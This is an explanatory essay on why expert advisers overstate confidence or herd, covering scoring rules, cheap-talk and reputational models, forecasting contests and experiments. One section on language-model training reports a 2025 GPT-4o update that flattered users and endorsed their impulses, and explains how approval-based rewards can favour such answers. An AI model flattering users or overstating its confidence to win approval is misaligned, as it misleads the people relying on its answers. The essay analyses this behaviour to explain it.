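# Why expert advisers overstate their confidence, and whether AI models trained on approval do the same

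## What does it mean to overstate confidence, and how can it be measured?

Speakers overstate their confidence when they express more certainty than their knowledge supports. Psychologists have mostly studied this as an error of judgment, while economists have asked when it benefits the speaker. Computer scientists now encounter it in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can state a falsehood in the same confident tone as a fact.

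Suppose a company wants to buy a smaller rival and asks an adviser whether the competition authority will allow it. After reading the file, the adviser believes the chance of approval is 60%, but she says 90%, and the company hires her. One outcome cannot show that she overstated her confidence, because approval would make her look excellent, and after a refusal she could remind the client that she never said 100%.

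The 90% is her *stated confidence*, which differs from what she believes. Her belief may also be wrong. If the authority approves only 40% of deals like this one, an honest 60% would also have been too high. An outsider who sees only the number and the outcome cannot tell whether the adviser reported more confidence than she had or sincerely overestimated her own judgment. One way to distinguish the two is to change what the adviser stands to gain and see whether her report changes. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) discusses comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with surveys that name them.

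Over many forecasts, we can at least see an adviser's total error. An adviser is *calibrated* when her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that claims she makes with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. An early example of poor calibration comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). It rained half the time when the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, and 40% of the time when it was between 60% and 79%.

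*Overprecision* is stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants. The stated probability can be too high, as with the rain, or the stated range too narrow. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reviews experiments in which people estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time. The paper distinguishes overprecision from overestimation (a student thinks she got five quiz questions right and got three) and from overplacement (she thinks she beat the class and did not). People often underestimate themselves on easy tasks, but overprecision is more consistent. Changing how experimenters ask the question makes it larger or smaller but does not reverse it. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether the authority will approve the deal, overestimation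 and overprecision are the same, because being too sure of an answer also means overestimating one's performance.

People are overprecise even when they answer trivia questions in a laboratory, where they have no client to impress, so some overprecision does not depend on incentives. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe people who know that their knowledge has gaps but do not know how to account for those gaps in the probabilities they report.

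### One forecast and four distortions

A forecast of a number shows the other ways in which a report can depart from a belief. Suppose that economists as a group expect growth of 2% next year, and that an adviser's own research points to 4%. She considers her research exactly as reliable as the consensus, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of one percentage point for each. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, define the honest forecast in such a case as a weighted average:

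h = (τs + νm) / (τ + ν)

Here m is the prior, which is what everyone expects before the adviser receives her private evidence, s. The weights ν and τ are the precisions of m and s, each equal to one divided by the squared typical error. With equal weights, the honest forecast is 3%, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the honest 90% range runs from about 1.8% to 4.2%. The table compares that report with four others. Its last column gives the chance, given the adviser's own beliefs, that growth will fall inside the range she announces as 90% certain.

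| Report | Growth | Announced 90% range | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0% | 1.8% to 4.2% | 90% |
| Overprecision | 3.0% | 2.5% to 3.5% | 52% |
| Exaggeration | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% | 59% |
| Herding | 2.5% | 1.3% to 3.7% | 82% |
| Sycophancy, to a client who expects 5% | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% | 59% |

*Exaggeration* means reporting an estimate farther from the prior or the consensus than one's own best estimate. *Herding* means reporting one that is closer. An adviser who herds understates what she has found, so she shouldn't be called overconfident, although her ranges also miss more often than they should. *Sycophancy* means moving an answer toward what the user already believes. In the table, the sycophantic and exaggerated reports are identical, but they would differ if the client expected 1%. The sycophantic adviser would then say 2%, while the exaggerating adviser would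 still say 4%. A test for sycophancy therefore has to vary the client's opinion and keep the question fixed.

Exaggeration and herding can be detected in a long record of forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an honest forecast has no correlation with its own error. If a forecaster exaggerates, her high forecasts tend to be too high and her low ones too low; if she herds, the pattern reverses. In years when growth turns out well above the consensus, honest forecasts usually fall short of actual growth, because forecasters are uncertain and give the consensus some weight. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this shortfall for herding.

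### Putting a price on a probability

Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated without checking the weather. Marinovic and colleagues cite a stronger result by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can come almost arbitrarily close to perfect calibration by randomising her forecasts in a suitably complicated way.

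Brier proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower *Brier score* is better. (Brier's own formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure; the figures here use the single version.) In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on average, while the ten actual forecasts averaged about 0.10 because the stated probability of rain was generally higher on the occasions when it rained.

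The score also has a property that matters more for advisers. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects to pay 0.3² = 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.7² = 0.49 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.21. If she reports 0.9, she expects to pay only 0.01 when it rains but 0.81 when it stays dry, and the average rises to 0.25. The general formula makes the reason plain. For a belief q and a report r,

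expected cost = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

She can't reduce the uncertainty in the first term. The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when r equals q. Reporting 0.5 also gives a loss of 0.25, so understating confidence is penalized exactly as much as overstating it by the same amount.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Some rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, 0.34 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do best by always claiming certainty. Brier's rule uses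 the squared distance instead, and Brier wrote that under it a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

The merger adviser believed the probability was 60%, so claiming 90% worsens her expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.33. But the client hired her before there was an outcome to score.

### Advice as cheap talk

Most advice is never scored. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when the words have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that it can still affect payoffs indirectly, because the listener acts on it. A job applicant who would be miserable in the wrong post has good reason to describe her ability truthfully. But if applicants want the better-paid post whatever their ability, they will all say they are able, and the employer learns nothing from what they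 say.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. Suppose the right share of a client's savings to put into a fund is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The adviser earns a commission and always wants the client to invest 0.1 more than is right. She can't credibly give an exact figure: if the client took it at face value she would inflate it, and if he subtracted 0.1 she would add another 0.1. Vaguer advice can still be credible. For these numbers, the equation that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT game theory course, gives exactly two credible messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The client invests the midpoint of whichever range he hears, 0.15 or 0.65. If the adviser knows the right share is exactly 0.3, she wants him to invest 0.4, which is 0.25 from either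 figure, so the two messages suit her equally. When the right share is lower she prefers the low message, and when it is higher she prefers the high one. If her bias reached 0.25, no message she sent would be informative.

This model predicts vague advice. The client knows about the commission and allows for it, so on average he isn't deceived, but he learns less than the adviser knows. Real speakers seem to reveal more. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged, as the theory implies, but were consistently more informative than it predicts.

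The fund adviser has a stake in the client's decision, while the merger adviser may not care whether the deal goes ahead but wants the client to think she is competent and hire her again. Ottaviani and Sørensen separate these motives by setting aside "partisan" forecasters, whose pay depends on the investments people make after hearing them, and studying forecasters who want the market to think they are well informed. This second situation, called *reputational cheap talk*, does not simply lead to bolder claims.

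### How developers train a language model

A language model has no fee and no career. Whether the comparison with advisers holds depends on how developers make one.

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that had been through only this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it added George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on new varieties of plants.

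Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Researchers can compare these probabilities, a rough counterpart to the adviser's private 60%, with the confidence a model states. A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calibration applies to probabilities over possible texts, but a reader sees only the one sentence the model produces.

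After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and then on human judgments. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

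P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead in reward score corresponds to raters preferring an answer about 73% of the time. So if raters chose the firmer of two equally correct answers that often, the fitted reward model would score it one point higher, whatever their reasons.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the developers' software scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. For mathematics, code and other questions with a known solution, developers can replace the reward model with a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

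If firm answers score higher, this procedure makes them more common, even if the model doesn't want approval or know that raters exist, and even if the developers don't intend it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, although the company's guidelines prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after releasing it.

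Kalai and colleagues observe that developers also use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. A habit that raises scores can therefore spread from one model to the next without anyone intending it.

Human advisers go through selection too, so overstatement can become more common among them even if incentives don't change what any of them says. Suppose a firm has a hundred advisers who all say what they believe, half of them calibrated and half sincerely overconfident. If clients renew more often with the ones who sound certain, and the firm lets the others go, after some years most of its advisers will be people who overstate their confidence, though none of them will ever have lied.

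Three questions follow. What do human advisers gain by saying something other than what they believe, and does that gain make them bolder, more cautious or vaguer? Does training on approval or on test scores put the same pressure on a language model, and do its answers show the effect? What scoring rule or contract would have made 60% the adviser's best answer?

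## Why would an expert who wants to look accurate hide what they know?

In economists' models, an adviser who wants to look well informed usually holds back some of what she knows, even when the client will eventually learn the outcome. The merger adviser is in this position. Her client will find out whether the authority approved the deal, which seems to give her a reason to tell him what she found. Yet in the leading examples, the adviser leans toward what everyone already expected. The standard prediction is therefore herding, and boldness appears only under further assumptions.

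Brier's formula fixes the penalty for every forecast in advance, but a client deciding whether to rehire an adviser has no such formula. He judges her by her record, and she can influence his judgment through what she tells him she found.

### From evidence to reputation

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, describe the relationship as a game. The adviser has some ability t, which neither she nor the client knows. She privately observes a signal s, her evidence about the state of the world x, which here is whether the authority will approve the deal. The higher her ability, the more her signal reveals about x. She then sends a message m, which costs her nothing and which she cannot prove. Later the client sees x, compares it with m and uses Bayes' rule to revise his opinion of her ability:

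revised belief in t = earlier belief in t × Pr(m | x, t) / Pr(m | x)

The fraction compares how likely an adviser of ability t was to send this message, given what happened, with how likely an adviser of unknown ability was to send it. The revised opinion is the adviser's reputation, which is all she cares about in this model.

To work out the fraction, the client needs a belief about how the expert turns evidence into messages. In an equilibrium, his belief is correct and she can't gain by changing what she does. There is always an equilibrium in which she says nothing useful and he ignores her. Whether there is also an honest one depends on what she knows and what everyone believed beforehand.

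### Evidence against a favourite

In the simplest version there are two outcomes and two possible signals. The signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2, so an adviser with t = 0 might as well toss a coin and one with t = 1 is always right. Let q be the prior chance of approval and E the adviser's expected ability. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2

With E = 0.6, her evidence is right 80% of the time, and she reports it honestly only if the prior chance of approval is between 20% and 80%. Suppose everyone initially puts that chance at 90%, and her evidence points to refusal. The probability that approval is coming and her evidence is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that refusal is coming and her evidence is right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. She therefore puts the chance of approval at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the client believes her reports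 and thinks better of her when they prove right, she will tell him that her evidence points to approval.

Suppose half of all advisers are strong, with evidence that is right 95% of the time, and half are weak, with evidence that is right 65% of the time. A trusting client starts out 50% sure that his adviser is strong. He becomes 59% sure if her report proves right and 12.5% sure if it proves wrong. If she has contrary evidence, she can expect him to end up, on average, 27% sure if she reports it and 45% sure if she reports the opposite.

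She should also now put the chance that she is a strong adviser at 27%. When an outcome is 90% likely, strong advisers see evidence against it 14% of the time and weak ones 38%. She therefore can't reveal her evidence about the deal without also revealing evidence about her competence.

If the adviser says "approval" whatever she finds, a client who understands this will ignore her and stay 90% sure of approval, although her evidence would have moved him to 69% or 97%. If he takes her at her word instead, he will go to 97% every time, even though the authority approves only 90% of such deals. So herding can leave a trusting client too certain, because an adviser who hides contrary evidence appears to confirm what he already thought.

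The expert can report honestly inside the range because contrary evidence is then strong enough to change her mind, so the honest report is also the one most likely to prove right. The range widens as her expected ability rises, and at E = 0.9 it runs from 5% to 95%. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* describes a related model of stock analysts in which a high reputation also makes herding less likely, because such analysts trust their own signals more and a bad outcome damages them less. Even inside the range, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. The equilibrium with useless reports remains, as does one in which she sometimes hides contrary evidence.

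### Following other experts, or the boss

The idea that reputation causes herding came from the study of company managers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Moreno de Barreda's (2011) lecture slides on the model, *Reputational Herding*, explain that smart managers observe parts of the same truth, while dumb ones observe unrelated noise. Two managers who disagree therefore both look less smart. Managers who make the same mistake share the blame, because observers can attribute it to bad luck that would have misled any smart manager.

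Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding doesn't need this shared information. In the merger example, suppose approval starts at an even chance and each adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time. The first adviser honestly reports that her evidence favours approval, which raises the chance to 80%, the edge of the range in which advisers report honestly. A colleague whose evidence favours refusal now thinks the two outcomes equally likely and is indifferent between reporting one or the other. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed a prior that produces this tie, so they needed shared information to break it.

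If the initial chance of approval is 60%, the first report raises it to 86%. A colleague with contrary evidence still thinks approval is more likely than not, so she repeats what the client has already heard. Every later adviser of the same ability does the same, so a client who collects ten opinions may have only one adviser's evidence.

In these models the outcome eventually becomes known. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) instead considers firms that rely on subjective evaluation, and finds that their workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. Suppose a boss wants a growth forecast, has a rough estimate, and will never learn anything better. His only way to make an employee research the question is to pay her more the closer her report comes to his estimate. If she knows nothing about his view, her best guess of it is her best guess of growth, so she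 reports honestly. But if she learns that he expects 5%, she will report 5% even if her own forecast is different.

This is sycophancy, and it is caused by the pay that was meant to make the expert do the research. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because leaving it out preserves honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

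Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Under Prendergast's model, a boss should hide his opinion until the report arrives, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. His explanation is a conjecture, but the mismatch is a real weakness in the model as an account of office life.

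An adviser has less reason to flatter a client who will see the outcome. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the client's opinion matters because it is also the adviser's own starting belief (the common prior). The adviser leans toward it because it helps predict the outcome.

### Why small lies are harder to prevent

If an adviser's evidence can point only one of two ways, the only possible lie is to report the opposite, which is often too risky. Most evidence comes in degrees, so an adviser can misreport it slightly.

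In the earlier growth forecast, the consensus is 2%, the expert's research points to 4%, and her best estimate is 3%. The client asks what her research found, believes the answer, and later judges her by how close it came to actual growth. She expects growth to be near 3%, so she tells him that her research found 3%. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that with bell-curve errors, the best lie is exactly this one, in which she presents her best estimate as if it were her raw evidence. The client then averages her 3% with the consensus and arrives at 2.5%.

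He could try to correct for this by doubling the distance between her figure and the consensus, but then she would say 2.5% to make him infer 3%. If he learned to multiply the distance by four, she would say 2.25%. No correction makes her exact figure credible. The commission-earning fund adviser had the same difficulty, but that adviser wanted the client to invest too much, whereas here nobody disagrees about what the client should do.

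Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the problem is general. When signals vary continuously and carry information about ability, there is no range of signals over which the adviser reports honestly, for an "open and dense" set of priors and of ways she might value her reputation. This means that an arbitrarily small change to those assumptions can end honest reporting wherever it occurs, and that small enough changes never restore it where it fails.

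They also give two exceptions. Honesty works when an adviser learns either the exact answer or pure noise, without knowing which, because the figure she received is the only single figure with any chance of being exactly right. It also works when nobody has any prior idea of the answer. Their example is a quantity equally likely to lie anywhere on a circle, which leaves the adviser no consensus to lean toward.

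The proof shows that she will want to misreport, but not in which direction. When the prior has a single peak and signals scatter symmetrically around the truth, she shifts her report toward the peak. In another of the paper's examples, a strong prior for one outcome makes every adviser want to claim more evidence for that outcome than she has, as in the merger case with a 90% favourite. A trusting client would then be more certain than the adviser is.

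### Direction without strength

These pressures would lead an adviser to misreport her evidence to a client who trusted her. A client who expects this discounts what he hears, but he may still learn something. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out how much he can learn when the adviser's signal runs from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the direction of the evidence and the size gives its strength. They found that she can credibly send at most two different messages, so she can tell the client which way her evidence points but not how strongly.

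The reason is easiest to see with two outcomes and an even prior. Let m be the average signal among advisers who send a given message. For an adviser whose own signal is s, their payoff formula reduces to

expected gain in reputation ∝ m(s − m) / (1 − m²E²)

For messages that favour approval, m is positive, so an adviser gains only if her evidence is stronger than that of the average adviser who sends the same message. Suppose advisers could say either "likely" or "very likely". An adviser at the border between the two has stronger evidence than the average adviser who says "likely", but weaker evidence than the average adviser who says "very likely". She expects to gain from saying "likely" and to lose from saying "very likely", so she says "likely", and the border moves up. The adviser at the new border makes the same choice, and this continues until nobody says "very likely".

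Allowing advisers to say "I can't tell" would cause the same unravelling, because the least certain advisers saying "approval" would switch to it. A plain choice between "approval" and "refusal" can survive. Advisers with weak evidence would prefer to say neither, but in this equilibrium the client interprets anything else as one of the two.

With E = 0.5, the adviser's belief in approval can lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. A client who hears "approval" should think it 62.5% likely, whether the adviser's belief is 51% or 75%. The message therefore makes a barely persuaded adviser look more confident than she is and a strongly persuaded one look less confident. These errors cancel on average, so the message is vague but doesn't overstate confidence overall. Ottaviani and Sørensen open the paper with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists are "better at predicting the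 direction than the actual magnitude of events".

The model doesn't determine which words or numbers she uses, because in cheap talk a message means whatever the client takes it to mean. If she states the belief he should form, she says 62.5% each time and is perfectly calibrated, although she has withheld much of what she knows. If she says "90%" by convention instead, and clients know this means 62.5%, a researcher who scored her forecasts would find severe overprecision even though she had misled nobody. A calibration record therefore can't show whether an adviser withholds information for the sake of her reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen propose checking whether her private evidence still helps predict the outcome once her report is taken into account, but they concede that researchers rarely have that evidence.

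Other results depend heavily on the assumed signal. In this model, with two outcomes and expected ability E = 0.5, an informative equilibrium exists only if the prior lies between about 49.3% and 50.7%. In the two-signal model, an adviser with the same expected ability can report honestly for priors from 25% to 75%. If errors follow a bell curve, she can always credibly report whether her evidence lies above or below the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a case with three messages by assuming that uninformed advisers tend to receive extreme signals, so a middling report reflects better on the adviser. In all these versions, her report loses some of the strength of the evidence, but the two-message limit and the exact thresholds don't hold in every version.

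Advisers may have a further reason to be vague if they dislike risks to their reputation. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) compares simple, unconditional advice ("take the treatment") with advice that specifies a condition ("take it if you develop this symptom"). The condition helps only if the expert is competent, so including it tests her competence. In one example, the patient initially thinks there is a 25% chance that the expert is competent. Simple advice is right half the time and leaves that belief unchanged. Conditional advice is right 60% of the time, but it raises the belief to 37.5% if it succeeds and lowers it to about 6% if it fails.

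The average is still 25%, so an expert who cared only about her average reputation would name the condition. An expert who fears losing reputation more than she values gaining the same amount may leave it out, even though she wants the patient to do well. In the example, she leaves it out once her reputation matters to her roughly three times as much as the patient choosing correctly. Her advice is worse because she hides her confidence in her own hypothesis.

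### Advisers who know how good they are

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows no more about her ability than the client does. That may be true of a newcomer, but an experienced adviser has seen her own record, and that knowledge can reverse her incentive.

Suppose that two advisers' research points to growth of 4%, while the consensus is 2% with a typical error of one point. The first adviser's research has a typical error of half a point, so when she weighs it against the consensus, her best estimate is 3.6%. The second adviser's research has a typical error of two points, so her best estimate is only 2.4%. Since better advisers have reason to depart further from the consensus, a client who expects each adviser to report her best estimate will take a large departure as a sign of ability. Both advisers will then want to report a larger departure than they believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen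 prove that an adviser wants to exaggerate in this way if errors follow a bell curve, she knows her own ability, and the client takes her report as her best estimate.

The result depends on how the client interprets the figure. If he takes it as the adviser's raw evidence, she still wants to shift it toward the consensus. In one example, this incentive is weaker for more able advisers.

The merger case shows what happens once the client understands the advisers' incentive. The prior chance of approval is again 90%, and half the advisers are strong and half weak, but now each knows which she is. After seeing evidence that points to refusal, a strong adviser thinks refusal 68% likely, while a weak one still thinks approval 83% likely. If each reported the outcome she thought more likely, only strong advisers would ever say "refusal". Saying it would prove that an adviser was strong, even if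 the authority then approved the deal, so weak advisers would want to say it too.

In the most informative equilibrium, a strong adviser reports her contrary evidence. With these numbers, a weak adviser who has such evidence reports it about 27% of the time, even though she considers the outcome she is predicting unlikely. Otherwise she predicts the favourite. Some bold predictions are therefore bluffs, but the client still learns something from a prediction of refusal, whereas he learned nothing when advisers did not know their own ability.

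A client who understands the equilibrium isn't fooled on average, so his advisers can't all be exaggerating. Among those who send the same message, some must be overstating their views and others understating them. Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples suggest that the ablest advisers more often understate theirs, because they send the same messages as less able colleagues with milder opinions. The result about exaggeration therefore shows that advisers are tempted to overstate, but they do so systematically only if the client fails to allow for that temptation.

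Competition between advisers doesn't necessarily change this. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an adviser who cares about her reputation relative to the others' behaves as if she were the only adviser, provided the advisers' errors are independent. Their result doesn't cover a contest in which only the best forecaster wins.

### The model in the laboratory

In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2022), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani supplied the advisers' private evidence themselves so that they could observe it. They recruited 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan and assigned each to be a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds.

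In each round a computer picked one of two urns with equal probability and drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The core was the state of the world, and the reporter saw only the shell. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn and were unrelated in the other. The evaluator read the reporter's message, saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned that probability in euros, so she was paid for seeming well informed.

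Either six or eight of the ten balls in each urn had blue cores, and everyone knew which, so blue was always the more likely core colour. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to report blue. One who saw an orange shell could report orange or claim to have seen blue, but she had to commit to a plan before the draw. This design allows herding, but it doesn't let reporters exaggerate or express degrees of confidence.

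With six blue cores, an orange shell means there is a two-thirds chance that the core is orange, and honesty is an equilibrium. With eight, the core is still blue with probability 57% after an orange shell, and the only equilibrium is to hide the shell. Once reporters had experience of the game, they chose the honest plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% of the time with eight. The difference supports the theory's main prediction, that a strong favourite discourages honesty. But even where honesty was an equilibrium, reporters hid contrary evidence about half the time. This is consistent with the theory, because always reporting blue is also an equilibrium there, but it shows that having an honest equilibrium isn't enough to produce honesty.

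Reporters varied widely around these averages. About 41% hid orange shells most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest in both, even when honesty cost them money. Only 15% switched from honesty to concealment, which is what the theory predicts people will do. In the condition where honesty was possible, reporters revealed less than the most informative equilibrium allows, whereas speakers in the earlier experiments, who had a stake in the client's decision, revealed more than the theory predicts.

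Evaluators penalized a false "blue" too heavily. When a reporter said blue and the core was orange, they put the probability of the informative urn at 35% on average with six blue cores and 30% with eight. Meloso and colleagues calculate that the right answers, given how often reporters lied, were 40% and 44%. A false "blue" should have counted for less with eight blue cores, because more reporters were saying blue regardless of what they had seen. Evaluators instead penalized it more, apparently because they treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as lies.

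Their harshness reduced the reward for hiding evidence, but not by enough to discourage it. With eight blue cores, concealment still raised a reporter's expected rating by about ten percentage points. With six, honesty raised the expected rating by only about two points more than concealment did, so reporters had little reason to learn to be honest.

To find out whether doubts about the evaluators were discouraging honesty, Meloso and colleagues ran further sessions in which a computer played the evaluator. When the program assumed every report was honest and applied Bayes' rule, use of the honest plan rose from 49% to about 66% with six blue cores. With eight it didn't change, as the theory predicts, because an evaluator that assumes honesty is then easy to exploit. Another version of the program started with no fixed assumption about reporters' honesty and updated its estimate from the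 reports it received. Reporters treated this version just as they had treated people. Many hid orange shells in the early rounds, so the program's estimate of their honesty never rose high enough to make honesty clearly worthwhile.

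## Do professional forecasters follow the crowd or exaggerate to stand out?

Professional forecasters mostly seem to exaggerate. The best tests of analysts' earnings forecasts find that analysts depart from the consensus by more than their evidence justifies, and an estimate for forecasts of economic growth also shows exaggeration. Stock recommendations look more like herding, and young analysts have reason to be cautious. The simplest reputational model predicts caution for everyone, so it can't fully explain these findings.

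That model leaves out rivalry. In the Milan experiment, an evaluator judged each reporter separately, but newspapers rank forecasters against each other. The Wall Street Journal surveys economists twice a year and typically rewards the most accurate one with a write-up. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the public remembers who came first more easily than the size of anyone's error, and they built a second theory in which forecasters gain only by coming first.

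### Why it pays to be right alone

Suppose two advisers on the merger both believe it has a 60% chance of approval, and the client will hire whichever one gets the better Brier score on this one deal. The first reports 60%. If the second also reports 60%, they tie and the client tosses a coin. If she reports 61% instead, she wins whenever the authority approves the deal, so her chance of being hired rises from 50% to 60%. Reporting 90% gives her the same 60% chance, because any figure above her rival's scores better if the authority approves the deal and worse if it refuses.

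Her rival can make the same calculation, so each has reason to raise her forecast above the other's until both claim certainty. Neither can then go higher, and an adviser who went lower would cut her chance of winning to 40%. Each again has an even chance of getting the job, but her expected Brier score has worsened from 0.24 to 0.40, and the client has heard two experts call a 60% chance a certainty. Brier's rule is proper for a forecaster who wants to minimize her own penalty, but it stops being proper when only her rank matters, because she no longer cares how badly she loses.

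With more rivals, some advisers do better by predicting the less likely outcome. If ten advisers all believe approval is 60% likely and all call it certain, they tie whatever the authority decides, and each has a 10% chance of the job. An adviser who called refusal certain instead would win alone 40% of the time. A split of six calling approval certain and four calling refusal certain is stable, because each adviser again has a 10% chance and would lower it by switching sides. The client then sees the advisers sharply disagree, although all ten hold the same belief.

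Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found the same pattern in a model of economic forecasters who all have the same information. Some of their customers monitor accuracy closely, while occasional customers go to whoever did best last time. In equilibrium, the forecasts spread out until they match the true probability distribution of the outcome, and the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray farthest from the consensus. They then examined twenty years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey. The consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many regularly departed from it by a substantial amount. The size of these departures varied by industry as the model predicts.

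Ottaviani and Sørensen give each forecaster private evidence as well. In a very large field, where those who are exactly right share the prize, a forecaster with evidence s who announces c can expect

prize ∝ q(c | s) / g(c | c)

Here q(c | s) is how likely she thinks it is that growth will be c, and g(c | c) measures how many rivals will have announced c if growth is c.

The economist whose research points to 4% growth when the consensus is 2% has an honest forecast of 3%. Suppose her rivals' research is as good as hers and they all report honestly. If she announces 4% instead of 3%, she is 63% less likely to be exactly right. But if she is right, she shares the prize with 78% fewer rivals, because few honest forecasters announce 4% even when growth will be 4%. Her expected prize rises by about 65%, and no other forecast would raise it more. Even a small move from 3% toward 4% helps her,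 because her chance of being right barely falls at first, while the number of rivals sharing the prize falls steadily.

When her rivals exaggerate too, they are less crowded around the consensus and she has less to gain by moving away from it. In equilibrium, each forecaster gives her private evidence the weight

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

where τ and ν are again the precisions of her evidence and of the prior. With equal precisions the weight is 0.62 instead of the honest 0.5, so she announces 3.24%.

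A reader who understands the contest can correct for the exaggeration. From 3.24% he can work out that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 4% and that her best estimate is 3%. An adviser who worries only about her reputation, by contrast, gives reports too vague for anyone to recover the evidence. Marinovic and colleagues therefore suggest that judging forecasters only against each other may yield more informative forecasts than judging each on her own, though readers who take those forecasts at face value will be misled.

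### Estimating the two motives together

Real forecasters presumably care about both reputation and rank, so Marinovic and colleagues combined the motives in one payoff:

U = (reputation)^δ × (contest prize)^(1 − δ)

When δ is zero, the forecaster cares only about the contest and exaggerates. As δ rises, concern for her reputation moves her forecast back toward the consensus. At exactly one value of δ, the two incentives cancel and she reports honestly. Above that value she herds, and at still higher values exact forecasts stop being credible and she can give only vague ones.

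They estimated the model from 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* collected at the end of each year, covering 1972 to 2004. The method uses how much growth varied, how much the forecasts varied, and how closely the two moved together. Forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, while honest ones would have given it 0.13. A forecaster whose best estimate was one point above the prior would therefore have announced a forecast about two points above it.

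The estimate of δ is 0.0047, with a standard error of 0.0030. Because δ has no natural scale, a small value doesn't necessarily mean little concern for reputation. With the other estimates held fixed, the model implies that forecasters would be honest at a δ of about 0.013 and vague above about 0.018. They therefore had roughly a third of the concern for reputation that would have made them honest, and the data can't rule out that they had none.

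I would not lean heavily on these figures.

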